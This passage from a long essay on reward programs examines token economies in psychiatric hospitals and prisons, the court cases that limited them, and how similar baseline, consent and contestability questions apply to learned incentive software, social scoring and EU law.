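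The clause would have been hard to enforce as written. Chatbots vary their replies, so almost any pleasing one could count as an unpredictable reward. Unpredictable rewards are also not harmful in themselves. The prize draws in Benishek and colleagues' trials are unpredictable by design, and they help people stay off drugs for a while. A narrower rule could cover features that companies deliberately add, such as surprise gifts, or affectionate messages timed to bring back a user who has stopped writing. Inspectors could find those in the company's code and records without judging whether a reply was charming. But the rule wouldn't cover a model that had learned to be more affectionate because affectionate replies kept people talking.

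### Stopping a system that learns

When an operator's software withholds some offers at random to learn their effect, it measures how people behave on days without an offer while the program is still running. They may behave differently after the program ends. The walking app, for example, estimates that each offer to Ana adds 0.3 of a walk, because during the program she walks on half the days with an offer and a fifth of the days without one.

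Suppose she had walked on 30 percent of days before the app existed, and now often skips a day without an offer because she expects a dollar tomorrow. Then each offer adds only 0.2 of a walk compared with her old habits, and each extra walk costs $2.50 instead of the $1.67 that the app calculates. On days without an offer, she walks less than she did before the program. The software would treat this drop as evidence that its offers work, and would direct more money to the people it had made most dependent. A company's own daily tests cannot reveal this. The company needs data on people who have never had the offers, or at least a record of what users did before the first one.

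Researchers do not yet seem to have run a trial that stops payments chosen by a learned policy and then follows people for months. The abstinence trials suggest that the follow-up should last at least six months, because prize draws still seemed to have a modest effect at three months but none at six. A useful trial would randomly assign people to the learned payments, flat payments of the same total value, or no payment, then stop all payments on the same day and keep counting walks. Comparing the two paid groups would show whether tailoring payments to each person makes the later drop in walking larger or smaller. Some users will delete the app once it stops paying them, so the city would need another way to reach them.

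## Which goods may be held back as rewards

The walking app and Anna State Hospital both rewarded approved conduct, but the hospital sold patients things they would have had at home. A patient who earned no tokens had nowhere to lock up her belongings and no screen to undress behind, while a user who deletes the app gives up a dollar on some days.

### Why a reward needs a shortage

The pull of a reward depends on the gap between what a person gets by earning it and what she has anyway:

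incentive = *B* − *F*

Here *B* is the value to a patient of what the tokens buy, and *F* is the value of what she gets free. Suppose a patient in an open dormitory values a private room at 10, a screen around her bed at 6, and no privacy at 0. The room is worth 10 to her as a reward if the hospital gives her no privacy, but only 4 if every bed has a screen. The hospital can raise the reward's value back to 10 by improving the room or by taking the screens away. Both give her the same reason to earn tokens, but taking the screens away costs the hospital less and leaves every patient who earns no tokens worse off.

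The federal government defended this kind of deprivation in the lawsuit over START, its program for troublesome prisoners. Men at the first level seem to have had very little access to visits, reading matter and exercise. According to Wexler, the government argued that it had to take privileges away so that it could offer them back as incentives. It added that by suing, the men had shown how much they wanted the privileges, and therefore how well these would work as rewards. Wexler called this a Catch-22, because a prisoner would be entitled only to the rights whose loss he did not challenge.

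The government was right that people work hard for what they badly miss, but that argument would justify withholding anything, and it is strongest for the things people need most. Reinforcement theory can predict which rewards will work, but it can't determine which ones an operator may withhold. In early 1974 the Bureau of Prisons decided to dismantle START, giving economic reasons and mentioning widespread misunderstanding of the program.

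### What Anna and Patton sold

Ayllon and Azrin chose rewards using the Premack principle, which holds that an activity a person does often can reward one she does rarely. They noticed that some patients hid possessions under their mattresses, so they sold keys to a locked cabinet. Other patients kept trying to hide in odd corners of the ward, so tokens bought a portable screen or the use of a bedroom with a door. Some patients liked to see the social worker or the psychologist, so the program sold appointments with them. It also sold religious services, writing materials and a chair of one's own.

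This method is good for discovering what people want, but it can't distinguish a preference from an unmet need. A woman who keeps her things under a mattress may enjoy collecting, or she may have nowhere safe to put them. She will work for a locker in either case. A learned reward policy has the same limitation. For example, drivers who respond strongly to same-day pay may be unable to buy fuel without it.

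Ayllon and Azrin had few rewards to offer the eight patients who never responded, because the only things those patients did often were eat and sleep. They suggested that future programs might have to control access to food and beds, and several later programs did.

The token economy at Patton State Hospital divided patients into three groups. Newcomers slept in a plain dormitory without curtains or bedspreads and ate at a crowded table from sectioned plastic dishes, with a large spoon as their only utensil. They could not wear their own clothes or leave the grounds, and the hospital limited their visitors. A technician who worked there wrote that patients could easily earn the few tokens that meals and a bed cost. That is a fair defense of the prices, but much of the deprivation came from the group system, since newcomers could not buy their way out of the dormitory at once with any number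 of tokens.

The loss was easier to measure at Richmond State Hospital in Indiana. The hospital used to move alcoholic patients, none of them psychotic, to an open ward with every available privilege after about a week. After it introduced tokens, the men had to buy their room and board and work their way up through two closed wards. *F* fell from nearly everything the hospital offered them to nearly nothing.

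### The list in *Wyatt*

The case that challenged such arrangements began in 1970, when a cut in Alabama's cigarette tax led the state to dismiss 99 employees of Bryce Hospital in Tuscaloosa, and patients and employees sued. The patients' lawyers soon widened the case to cover general conditions at the hospital. Its roughly 5,000 patients had no furniture for their clothes and no partitions between the toilets, and the state spent less than 50 cents a day on each patient's food.

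Judge Frank Johnson held that people a state confines for treatment have a constitutional right to receive it. In *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1972), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, he then listed what the hospitals had to provide. The table compares his list with what the token wards charged for or withheld.

| Good | On a token ward | Under the *Wyatt* order |
|---|---|---|
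| Privacy | Anna sold screens and the use of a room with a door | Screens or curtains in shared rooms, with at most six patients to a room |
| Storage | Anna sold keys to a locked cabinet | A closet or locker for each patient |
| Seating | Anna sold the use of a personal chair | A chair and a bedside table for each patient |
| Bed | Patton charged one token a night | A comfortable bed with regular changes of linen |
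| Food | Patton charged one token a meal | Satisfying menus that meet national dietary allowances |
| Clothes | Patton barred newcomers from wearing their own | Patients' own clothes, unless a professional finds them dangerous or unsuited to treatment |
| Visitors | Patton limited them for newcomers | The same rights as in other public hospitals, unless a professional restricts them in writing |
| Fresh air | Anna sold walks and access to the grounds | Regular and frequent time outdoors, unless there is a medical reason against it |
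| Worship | Anna sold attendance at services | Available to every patient who wants it |
| Television | Anna sold viewing | A set in the day room |
| Movies and store goods | Anna sold both | Not on the list |

A companion order for the Partlow institution, also titled *Wyatt v. Stickney*, required staff to give residents the materials they needed to write letters. The hospital at Anna had sold these for tokens too. Both orders barred the institutions from making privileges depend on maintenance work.

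Wexler concluded that the usual rewards would become legally unavailable. He was right about the bed, the locker and the food, but Johnson allowed exceptions for some other goods. A therapist could have withheld a patient's own clothes by calling them unsuited to a treatment that used them as a reward. The therapist could also have restricted visits, but only with a written order renewed at each review of the patient's treatment.

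The patients' right to the least restrictive conditions needed for the purposes of commitment left another loophole. Behavior therapists could argue that treatment was one of those purposes, and that selling access to the grounds for tokens was part of the treatment. Wexler anticipated this argument and thought it distorted the principle.

Johnson did not review a token program, and none seems to have been running at the Alabama hospitals. His list of rights threatened token economies only because it happened to include the goods they offered in exchange for tokens. Wexler thought a later court might apply such rights only in hospitals without a reward program, but he considered this unlikely.

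### The appeal and later limits

Alabama appealed. Governor George Wallace argued that custody alone was enough, because a state could commit people who needed care simply to relieve their families of providing it. In *Wyatt v. Aderholt* (1974), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected this argument and upheld the right to treatment. It did not decide whether the Constitution required each item on Johnson's list, such as a locker, because the two sides had agreed on many of the standards beforehand.

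The US Supreme Court later took a narrower view in *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), a case about a man with a profound intellectual disability whose mother alleged that he had been injured at least 63 times in a Pennsylvania institution. The Court recognized rights to reasonably safe conditions, to freedom from unreasonable restraint, and to the minimal training those two rights might require. It also told judges to presume that a qualified professional's decision was valid. Pennsylvania had conceded that the man was entitled to adequate food, shelter, clothing and medical care. After *Youngberg*, a hospital would have had great difficulty defending the practice of charging tokens for meals, but it might have defended charging them for screens as professional judgment.

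Even in Alabama, patients could not count on getting what the list required. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that a court put the state's mental health department into receivership in 1980 and approved a settlement in 1986. In 1997 another judge found that the department still fell short on privacy, visits, exercise, time outdoors and religion, among other things. The case ended in December 2003, more than 31 years after Johnson wrote the list.

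Treatment guidance has since adopted part of the idea. *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia* reports a recommendation that token programs run in safe settings where patients have access to basic amenities, and that they avoid punishing consequences.

### Above and below the baseline

Wexler used the *Wyatt* list of entitlements to divide rewards into two kinds. The first kind is goods on the list, such as a bed or a meal, which a hospital can use as rewards only by first taking them away from the patient. The second is goods beyond the list, such as extra money or mail-order goods, which add to what the patient has. A hospital can offer these, and a patient who turns them down keeps everything she is entitled to. Whether she may agree to give up an entitlement is a question of consent.

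Many behavior therapists objected that giving patients food, beds and privacy for free would ruin the treatment for those who most needed it. Apathetic patients, they said, would have no reason to do anything and would stagnate on the back wards.

Their best example was LM, a severely depressed and very obese woman of 33 on her third stay in the Nevada State Hospital. She had told staff that the worst moment of her day was undressing in front of the five other women in her dormitory. She and her therapist agreed that she would earn tokens by losing weight and could spend them only on renting a private room. She lost a great deal of weight and kept it off. Her depression lifted, and she left the hospital and was doing well.

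Under *Wyatt*, LM would have had a curtain around her bed from the first night. The hospital could have hung one at any time to end the humiliation it was using as an incentive. Wexler accepted that she would then presumably have been less eager for the room. A hospital could still have rented her one, because Johnson did not promise anyone a single room. In the earlier example, a free screen cut the room's value as a reward from 10 to 4. Her case can't show whether the smaller incentive would have been enough. It is also only one case, which the therapist chose to write about because the plan worked.

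Wexler replied that the therapists had not tested their claim that nothing less than withholding basics would work. If they could prove it, he wrote, perhaps the law should be reconsidered, but he doubted that they could. George Fairweather, who combined social psychology with behavior modification, used only money and passes as rewards and gave patients food, beds, recreation and access to the grounds as a right. His system seemed at least as good as token wards at returning long-stay patients to the community. Wexler conceded that it could also be harsh, since a whole group of patients could lose money or passes together.

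Therapists had also never had to look hard for other rewards. Wexler noted that some long-stay patients would work for the chance to feed kittens or to have their eggs soft-boiled instead of hard-boiled. An operator who wants to stay above the baseline can use such unusual preferences as rewards, because people have no general right to these things.

Later programs give Wexler some support. LePage's acute ward and the Italian prison relied on small extras such as movies and pastries, so staff can at least run a program without making patients buy their beds with tokens. It is still unknown whether such rewards would have motivated the eight patients at Anna.

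The therapists also complained that judges without psychological training were banning accepted treatments. Wexler answered that leading experts had testified in *Wyatt*, and that the American Psychological Association had taken part and agreed to most of the rights.

Wexler tells an anecdote about an unnamed therapist, at an unnamed hospital, who got around the new rule on meals. The therapist had been selling meals for tokens. When he had to provide nutritious food to everyone, he put all the courses through a blender and served the result free. Patients who wanted their courses separate and recognizable still had to pay in tokens.

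The mush met the nutritional standard but probably failed the *Wyatt* order as a whole, which also required satisfying menus. An operator who may not take a good away can still make the free version worse, which lowers *F* almost as effectively. A rule that guarantees a good, such as food, therefore protects people less than one that also sets its quality.

### A baseline for software

Most apps cannot withhold beds and meals as Patton did, because their users sleep and eat elsewhere. But a few kinds of software control things people can't easily replace, and their designers face the same question as the ward's staff about what may be held back. It seems useful to ask whether the good already belongs to the person and whether she could get through the month without it.

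Wages already earned meet both conditions. Suppose a driver has earned £450 by Friday at the agreed rates. The company may offer her another £50 for finishing 40 trips by Sunday, but it should not hold back £50 of the £450 until she finishes them. The incentive to keep driving is £50 either way, but if she stops on Friday, she has £450 under the first arrangement and £400 under the second.

A company could get around this rule by cutting its rates and offering the difference as a bonus, which would be its version of the mush meal. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare what a driver with no bonus receives now with what she would have received before the cut.

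Bank accounts are already close to a baseline good in Europe. A 2014 European Union directive gives people who live legally in the EU a right to a basic payment account. A bank can still compete for customers with better interest rates or lower fees, but it can't reserve the basic account for people whose habits it approves of.

Accounts on other platforms vary more in how much people depend on them. Someone who loses a game account may miss it, while a driver who loses a ride-hailing account loses her job. The company must be able to suspend a dangerous driver for safety, but suspension should not become the lowest level of a reward scheme. People should keep access to their own photos, messages and unspent balance whatever their score, because the company is only holding these for them.

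Public benefits are the closest case to Patton, since they may decide whether a person eats. Many welfare systems already cut payments to people who miss appointments, so governments disagree about where this baseline lies. Software makes such cuts easier to impose. A clerk who has to sign each deduction may overlook a small lapse, but a program can deduct a few dollars for every late form. An agency that wants to encourage attendance could instead pay a small supplement on top of the full benefit. That costs more, for the same reason that leaving the screens up would have cost a ward more.

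### The European ban on social scoring

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act instead bans some AI systems that score people over time on their social behavior or personal traits. The ban applies if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. It covers companies as well as governments.

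The European Commission (2025) interprets this in *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices*. A life insurer may not set premiums using bank records of spending unrelated to the insurance. A car insurer may charge a driver more if data from the driver's own vehicle show dangerous driving and the increase is proportionate. An online shop may give quicker refunds to customers who rarely return goods.

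By that reading, a city could pay Ana for walking to work, but it could not let software use her walking record to decide her place in the queue for public housing. The ban is weaker against an operator who stays within one setting. If a hospital's software scored patients on their conduct in the hospital and charged them for meals there, the data and the treatment would come from the same setting, so the patients would have to argue that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate. They would not have needed that argument under Johnson's list, which protected meals regardless of a patient's conduct or score.

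The ban also applies only to AI systems, and under the Act these do not include software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A fixed table of points, like the one at Achievement Place, would therefore fall outside this article, although other laws might apply.

The ban took effect on February 2, 2025. Fines became possible that August, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the ban, but many countries missed the August deadline for naming them, so enforcement began unevenly. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides what the article means.

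### China's lists and scores

Chinese social credit is a collection of separate systems built by ministries and cities, not the single national score for every citizen that people often describe. The systems were built under the State Council's 2014 plan, which set out a broad program to make companies, officials and individuals keep their obligations. Much of the activity concerns businesses.

The part of China's social credit system that affects individuals most is a court-run blacklist of people who could pay a court judgment but have not. Separate rules from the Supreme People's Court bar people under a spending restriction from flying and from taking the fastest trains, though not ordinary ones. By the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets, made by a smaller number of people.

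These restrictions punish a specific failure to pay, and paying ends them. People can still take ordinary trains, which gives them a minimum of mobility, similar to a baseline a court might design. But someone who has to reach a sick parent 2,000 kilometers away may not get there in time on a slow train.

Some cities have also scored residents. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each adult at 1,000 points, which officials raised or lowered for listed acts. High scorers got benefits such as deposit-free use of public bicycles and discounts on winter heating. In 2019 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Guidance from the State Council's office in December 2020 required agencies to base penalties on law or central policy. A central plan in March 2025 still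 created no national score for individuals.

The 2019 rule is almost the same as Wexler's distinction. It would keep city scores above the baseline if a discount is always a reward.

### Points in the Xinjiang camps

Chinese authorities ran a far harsher system in the camps of Xinjiang, where they detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial. The *China Cables* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2019) include a leaked operating directive from 2017. The regional party commission in charge of security issued it under the name of Zhu Hailun, then a senior security official there.

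The directive required staff to score each detainee on ideological transformation, study and training, and obedience to discipline. It tied the scores to rewards, punishments and contact with family. Detainees generally had to stay at least a year, and their assessments counted toward release. The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabrications and described the camps as vocational training centers.

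The Xinjiang camps had every part of a token economy, including target behaviors, a written score and back-up rewards that staff could withhold because they controlled everything. Patients at Anna State Hospital also worked for time with people they wanted to see, though those people were the hospital's own staff. Xinjiang's operators went much further by making a detainee's freedom and contact with his family depend on whether he appeared to have changed his beliefs. Like John's nurse, they could observe only what detainees said and did.

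The same directive required staff to let detainees phone relatives every week and hold a video call every month. This baseline on paper gave little protection to detainees who had no lawyer or court to complain to, and whose families could not safely ask why a call had not come.

### When nearly everyone has the discount

Rules that allow rewards and forbid penalties assume that an operator can tell them apart. A discount makes that difficult. Suppose a health insurer needs an average of $100 a month from each customer and takes $20 off the bill of anyone who logs enough steps. If a share *s* of customers qualify, the standard price *P* has to cover the discount:

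*P* = 100 + 20*s*

The table assumes that the steps do not change anyone's medical costs.

| Share with the discount | Standard price | Discounted price | Change for those without it | Change for those with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $102 | $82 | +$2 | −$18 |
| 50% | $110 | $90 | +$10 | −$10 |
| 95% | $119 | $99 | +$19 | −$1 |

The insurer offers the same $20 discount throughout. When one customer in ten qualifies, the discount is mostly a benefit to the customers who walk. When 95 percent qualify, they each pay $1 less than the average premium, and the remaining 5 percent pay $19 more. This penalty grows each time another customer signs up, without the company having to raise it.

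The 5 percent will include people who have bad knees, use wheelchairs, or do not want to send an insurer a record of their movements, and lazy people are unlikely to be the majority. Refusing also becomes more noticeable as it becomes rarer, and the company may start to treat it as a sign of poor health.

The insurer could reply that walkers cost less to treat. If the program makes them healthier and saves $20 a month on each, the company can charge them $80 and everyone else the original $100. Then the discount is a reward even if 95 percent receive it, since nobody pays more than before. But if the walkers were already healthier, the program has only sorted customers by cost. The insurer might defend the higher price as accurate, but could no longer call the program an incentive to walk. A trial that offered the discount to a random half of its customers would help tell these cases apart.

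The European Commission's guidelines note that favoring some people can mean treating others less favorably. American rules for workplace health plans generally let employers tie up to 30 percent of the cost of coverage to health targets, but require them to offer a reasonable alternative to people for whom a target is medically unsuitable. Neither the guidelines nor the rules specify when a popular discount has become a surcharge.

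We could do that by comparing the standard price with what it would have been without the program. In the example, the standard price should stay at $100 unless medical costs rise for other reasons, and the insurer should pay for the discount from the savings it claims. If half the customers qualify and there are no savings, the discount costs the insurer an average of $10 a customer, so the insurer would have a strong reason to find out whether the program improves anyone's health.

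## Consent, exit and the right to a hearing

A customer who turns down the insurer's discount pays more but keeps her insurance, and she can look for another insurer. The men in START, the federal prison program that took privileges away in order to offer them back, had no such choice. Officials placed them in the program without asking, and a man who refused to take part could spend a year at the lowest level.

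### Inside START

The Bureau of Prisons opened START (Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training) in September 1972 at its medical center in Springfield, Missouri. The program was for men held in segregation, locked away from other inmates, at other federal prisons. Norman Carlson, the Bureau's director, told Congress that these men had an average of 21 disciplinary reports each and had spent about half their time in prison in segregation (House Judiciary Committee, *Behavior Modification Programs in the Federal Bureau of Prisons*, 1974). Carlson thought locking people up alone was among the most harmful things a prison did, and wanted to try something else.

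The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri decided the prisoners' lawsuit, *Clonce v. Richardson*, in 1974. Both sides agreed on most of the facts, which put the program's workings on record. A warden referred a man, officials in Washington reviewed his file, and the Bureau told him only after it had accepted him. He got no hearing and had no way to object. The program aimed to make him fit for an ordinary prison and did not claim to prepare him for life outside.

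A prisoner in START began at an orientation level, where he could have a Bible and his hometown newspaper but not *Ebony*, *Jet* or books on Chicano rights. He could buy nothing at the commissary, and he got two showers and two hours of exercise a week. Muslim prisoners could not consult a Muslim leader. Staff continuously monitored what the men did and said, and covered the door windows of some cells for up to six weeks to stop the men inside from disturbing others. The two sides agreed in court that START prisoners had the same visiting rights as ordinary inmates, although Wexler believed that the program severely restricted visits.

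A man needed "good days" to move up. According to *Behavior Modification Programs*, a 1975 report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, staff rated him acceptable or unacceptable every day in 12 areas, from personal hygiene to work and recreation.

| Level | Good days required | Streak required |
|---|---|---|
| I | 20 | None |
| II | 25 | None |
| III | 30 | None |
| IV | 30 | 7 in a row within the last 10 days |
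| V | 30 | 10 in a row within the last 15 |
| VI | 30 | 14 in a row within the last 20 |
| VII | 30 | 20 in a row within the last 25 |
| VIII | Eligible for transfer | |

The total is 195 good days. As a man rose, his pay in the unit's brush factory went from 21 to 31 cents an hour, and his commissary allowance went up to $35 a month. The largest reward came at the end, when staff recommended restoring all the "good time" (days off his sentence) he had forfeited. Carlson told Congress that one graduate had already left prison because of it.

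The streak rules gave the raters power over how long a man stayed at a level. Suppose a good day required all 12 ratings to be acceptable, and staff found a man acceptable 99 times in 100. His chance of a good day would be 0.99¹², or about 0.89, and he would need 89 days on average to get the 20 good days in a row that level VII required. An officer who disliked him could keep him there much longer.

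A man who refused to take part in START left his cell only for two hours of recreation a week and the few minutes it took to fetch his meals. Men at levels II to VI spent about six and a half hours a day outside theirs. Even men who met all the requirements could not always leave the program, because any warden could refuse to accept them. GAO found that some of them stayed for extended periods afterward.

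### Nineteen men or twenty-three

The court counted 19 participants and GAO counted 23. According to Carlson's testimony, officials considered 99 men and judged that 26 met the criteria. Three of those never transferred because the program was closing, which leaves GAO's 23. The Bureau later removed four more after deciding that they had not met the criteria, which leaves the court's 19. The records still don't match exactly, because GAO's list marks five men as ineligible or unsuitable instead of four, and the court's breakdown of its 19 men adds up to 18.

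The choice of total matters because the Bureau claimed ten successes.

| What counts as success | Men | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson's count of completions | 10 | 19 | 53% |
| The same ten, out of everyone placed in START | 10 | 23 | 43% |
| Completed before the program closed | 7 | 23 | 30% |
| Completed and adjusting acceptably in August 1974 | 6 | 23 | 26% |

The Bureau raised its count from seven to ten by including three men who were in the upper levels when START closed. Four of the ten were back in long-term segregation by August 1974, although two of them had managed outside it for six months first. Robert Kastenmeier, chairman of the House subcommittee, had visited Springfield and said he found only one prime example of success.

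GAO called START's accomplishments unclear. The Bureau compared the program with everything else it had tried with such men, almost all of which had failed. GAO thought definite goals and a control group would have been a better test. Carlson noted that most of the men whom prisons had referred but START had not accepted were still in segregation. But officials had chosen who got in, so the rejected men were not a fair comparison. Six of the 23 men were doing acceptably, which could be a real achievement with prisoners this difficult or roughly what would have happened anyway.

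### A hearing, whatever the program is called

The government told the court that the men had lost nothing by the transfer, since they came from segregation, and that judges should not review where the Bureau placed its prisoners. It also argued that the men's complaints proved the privileges were good incentives, an argument Wexler called a Catch-22.

Judge John Oliver appointed three experts whom both sides accepted: Harold Cohen, William DeRisi and Nathan Azrin, the co-founder of the token economy at Anna. They visited Springfield in November 1973. One wrote a generally favorable report, another wrote a generally unfavorable one, and the third liked the design but firmly believed that all such programs should be voluntary. Oliver did not say in his opinion who held which view.

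Before the judge could rule, Carlson announced in February 1974 that START would close by March 1. He said there were too few suitable men, with only three referrals in six months. This explanation is plausible, since GAO calculated that START cost about $46 a day per prisoner, compared with $21 for the medical center as a whole. But the Bureau was also running a long-term control unit at Marion, Illinois, which had taken in 134 men by that month, and GAO found little difference between the written criteria for the two programs. A federal commission's chapter, *Nature of Research Involving Prisoners*, says the Bureau abandoned START under considerable criticism and after some court challenges. Cost and outside pressure probably both contributed to the closure.

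The Bureau argued that the closure left the court nothing to decide. Oliver disagreed on one point, because Carlson had told Congress that the Bureau would go on using behavior modification "whenever appropriate." He ruled that moving a prisoner into START without a hearing violated the prisoner's right to due process, and that the same would be true of any similar program in the future.

Oliver thought it irrelevant whether the Bureau called START treatment or punishment. He asked whether the transfer had brought a major change in the conditions of a man's confinement. It had, even for men who came from segregation, where they could have had a wider choice of reading, could in most cases have attended religious services, and would not have been under constant observation. Nor could a prison have made them take part in a program to win back ordinary privileges. Oliver also gave weight to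 START's purpose, since its procedures were "designed and implemented to change a man's mind."

He required the hearing that the US Supreme Court had just set for serious prison discipline in *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974). The prisoner gets written notice, a chance to answer and usually to call witnesses, and a written statement of the reasons, but has no right to a lawyer. GAO's list suggests that such a hearing would have been useful. Two of the 23 men turned out to be psychotic, which should have kept them out of START, but they spent three and six months there. Staff found another three unsuitable after two weeks to eight months.

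Carlson later said that START would have avoided the criticism if the Bureau had called it an "experiment in control." Perlin replied that a program's name cannot protect it from the courts, which is consistent with Oliver's ruling.

### Whether a prisoner may refuse

The prisoners had also asked whether a man could withdraw from START at any time without penalty. Oliver declined to answer because they had all gone back to their old prisons and there was no program left to withdraw from, but he remarked that a prisoner "may not have a constitutional right to prevent such experimentation." Under his ruling, a prisoner could argue that he did not belong in the program, but the Bureau could still put him in it against his will.

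The Bureau itself went further at its new research prison in Butner, North Carolina. Martin Groder, the warden-designate, told Congress that a prisoner would have to sign a release before transferring there, that nobody would hold a refusal against him, and that he could sign out and return to his old prison. When Butner opened in 1976, its programs were voluntary, and staff could change them only with the inmates' approval.

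The Supreme Court has since both extended and narrowed prisoners' right to a hearing. In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), it held that Nebraska could not move a prisoner to a mental hospital without notice, a hearing and an independent decision-maker. It relied on the stigma of the hospital together with the "mandatory behavior modification" he would undergo there, which is close to Oliver's reasoning. But in *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), it held that a Hawaii prisoner had no right to such procedures before 30 days in disciplinary segregation. A prisoner now generally has to show an "atypical and significant hardship" compared with ordinary prison life. Men who came from segregation, as those in START did, might find that hard to prove.

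Robert Lile, the prisoner in *McKune v. Lile* (2002), was serving a sentence for rape when Kansas told him to enter a treatment program. The program required him to admit his crime and list his past sexual conduct, including acts the state could still prosecute. If he refused, he would move to a higher-security unit and a lower privilege level, with fewer visits, lower earnings, less to spend at the canteen and no television of his own. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that these losses did not compel him to incriminate himself. An American prison may therefore impose serious losses on prisoners who refuse, as long as what they lose counts as a privilege.

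### A consent that cancels the reward

The law was moving toward a right to refuse drastic treatment. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that Iowa could not give inmates a drug that made them vomit, as a response to misbehavior, unless they consented and could withdraw their consent at any time. Wexler saw that such a right would cause a problem on a token ward, because a patient who could regain every good by withdrawing her consent would have little reason to work for any of them.

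The earlier example of the open dormitory shows when this happens. A patient values a screen around her bed at 6 and a private room at 10. Suppose she rates the burden of the day's chore at 2.

| What she does | The screen is the reward | The room is the reward, and the screen is free |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chore | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Stays in the program but skips the chore | 0 | 6 |
| Withdraws her consent | 6 | 6 |

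If the hospital must give her a screen whenever she withdraws, she always does better by withdrawing than by working for it. A more valuable screen would make no difference, because she would get the same screen without working. Withdrawing does not get her the private room, so she does the chore for it unless she would rather have the screen and skip the chore. The puzzle therefore arises only below the baseline.

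Wexler concluded that an operator could offer rewards above the baseline on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, even without formal consent. That is right about the rewards but doesn't address the monitoring. A patient who doesn't want the private room offered as a reward may still object to a nurse recording how often she washes, so she needs a way to refuse the monitoring as well.

The puzzle also depends on the patient wanting only the goods. LM, the woman in Nevada who earned a private room by losing weight, wanted to lose the weight. Some people trying to quit smoking deposit money they forfeit if they fail, because they want something at stake. If our patient valued having done her chore at 3, working for the screen would be worth 7 to her and withdrawing only 6. A right to withdraw does the most damage to programs whose targets matter to the operator but not to the participant, which is a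 good reason to grant it. A delay of a day or two before a withdrawal takes effect might make sense, so that one bad evening does not end a program the patient wants, but a longer wait would mostly serve the operator.

People disagree about whether a confined person can consent at all. In 1973, a Michigan court considered the case of a man who had agreed to experimental brain surgery after the state had detained him for many years. The court held that valid consent requires competence, knowledge and voluntariness, and that his consent could not be voluntary while his privileges and release depended on pleasing the staff. The risk from a token program is far smaller, but a patient who signs up because she thinks the staff will remember a refusal has not really chosen. Groder tried to deal with this by promising to hold nothing against those who declined.

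Two articles from 1976, by Douglas Biklen and Peter Zeldow, report that patients on token wards were angry about the programs. Their anger is a harm that counts of completed chores leave out, though it does not show that tokens failed to change behavior. Rudi Clemons, a former prisoner, wrote in *Proposed Legal Regulation of Applied Behavior Analysis in Prisons* that outsiders could not understand inmates' attitudes to such programs without understanding prison life. Kazdin advised operators to give participants a say in the design and let them leave without a penalty. Both steps would also help the operator evaluate the program, since one that people leave as soon as they can probably has the wrong targets or prices.

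### Agreeing with a click

A driver who joins a ride-hailing platform taps a button to accept its terms. She is competent, but the Michigan court's other two requirements are harder to meet. If a model will set each offer and change its rule as it learns, she cannot know what she is agreeing to, and at most she agrees to let the company decide.

Frequent small changes also make it hard to say when she should be asked for her consent again. Suppose her hourly pay falls by 1 percent a week. No single cut comes close to the "major change" that Oliver looked for, but after a year she earns 0.99⁵², or 59 percent, of her old rate. A company could compare current terms with those she last agreed to, and ask again whenever the gap passes a fixed size, such as 5 percent.

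A platform worker's consent is voluntary only if she can afford to say no. If she earns £450 a week on the platform and the best other work would pay £330, the company can make her terms up to £120 a week worse before she would be better off leaving. In practice it can usually go further, because she cannot take her ratings with her and has a car loan to cover while she looks for work.

The company can still follow Kazdin's advice if drivers can leave the incentive scheme without leaving the job. It could publish a standard rate with no personalized bonuses or targets, and let any driver choose it without affecting how many trips she gets. The standard rate would do what the free screen does in the table, and a bonus that people still wanted on top of it would be a reward they had chosen. The company could no longer pay each driver the least she would accept.

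### What European law lets people contest

The EU's AI Act restricts some kinds of influence whether or not people have agreed to them. Alongside the ban on social scoring, Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since February 2025 and cover only systems that materially distort behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

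A model that learned to send a driver its lowest offers in the week before her loan payment would come close to exploiting her economic situation. Lack of intent would not excuse the company, because the ban covers a system's effect as well as its objective. But she would have to show that the offers changed what she did and harmed her significantly, and an extra evening of driving for poor pay might not be enough. The ban is better suited to cases such as the European Commission's example of targeting people in financial distress with ruinous loans. Courts do not seem to have ruled yet on how much harm is needed. The Act's preamble leaves room for lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with a patient's explicit consent, so a properly run token ward would probably remain legal.

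Data-protection law deals more directly with Oliver's question. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that affect them significantly. It makes exceptions for explicit consent and for decisions necessary to a contract, but even then a person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give, and regulators doubt that workers can give it freely to an employer. Companies therefore tend to rely on the contract, and a worker's main protection is the right to contest a decision.

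Several rulings have given that right some substance. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their review was little more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that an Austrian woman who had been refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a complex formula would not have been enough.

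The rules have since changed for British drivers, whose records the Oxford researchers studied. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make automated decisions in more circumstances but keeps the rights to an explanation, to human intervention and to challenge the result.

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes furthest for people who work through apps. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law, and a worker's protection depends on how her country has done so. It requires platforms to:

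- tell workers which automated systems they use, what the main factors are and how a worker's own behavior affects the results;
- have a person, not software, decide to suspend or close an account;
- give written reasons for such decisions and for refusing to pay, and answer a request for review within two weeks;
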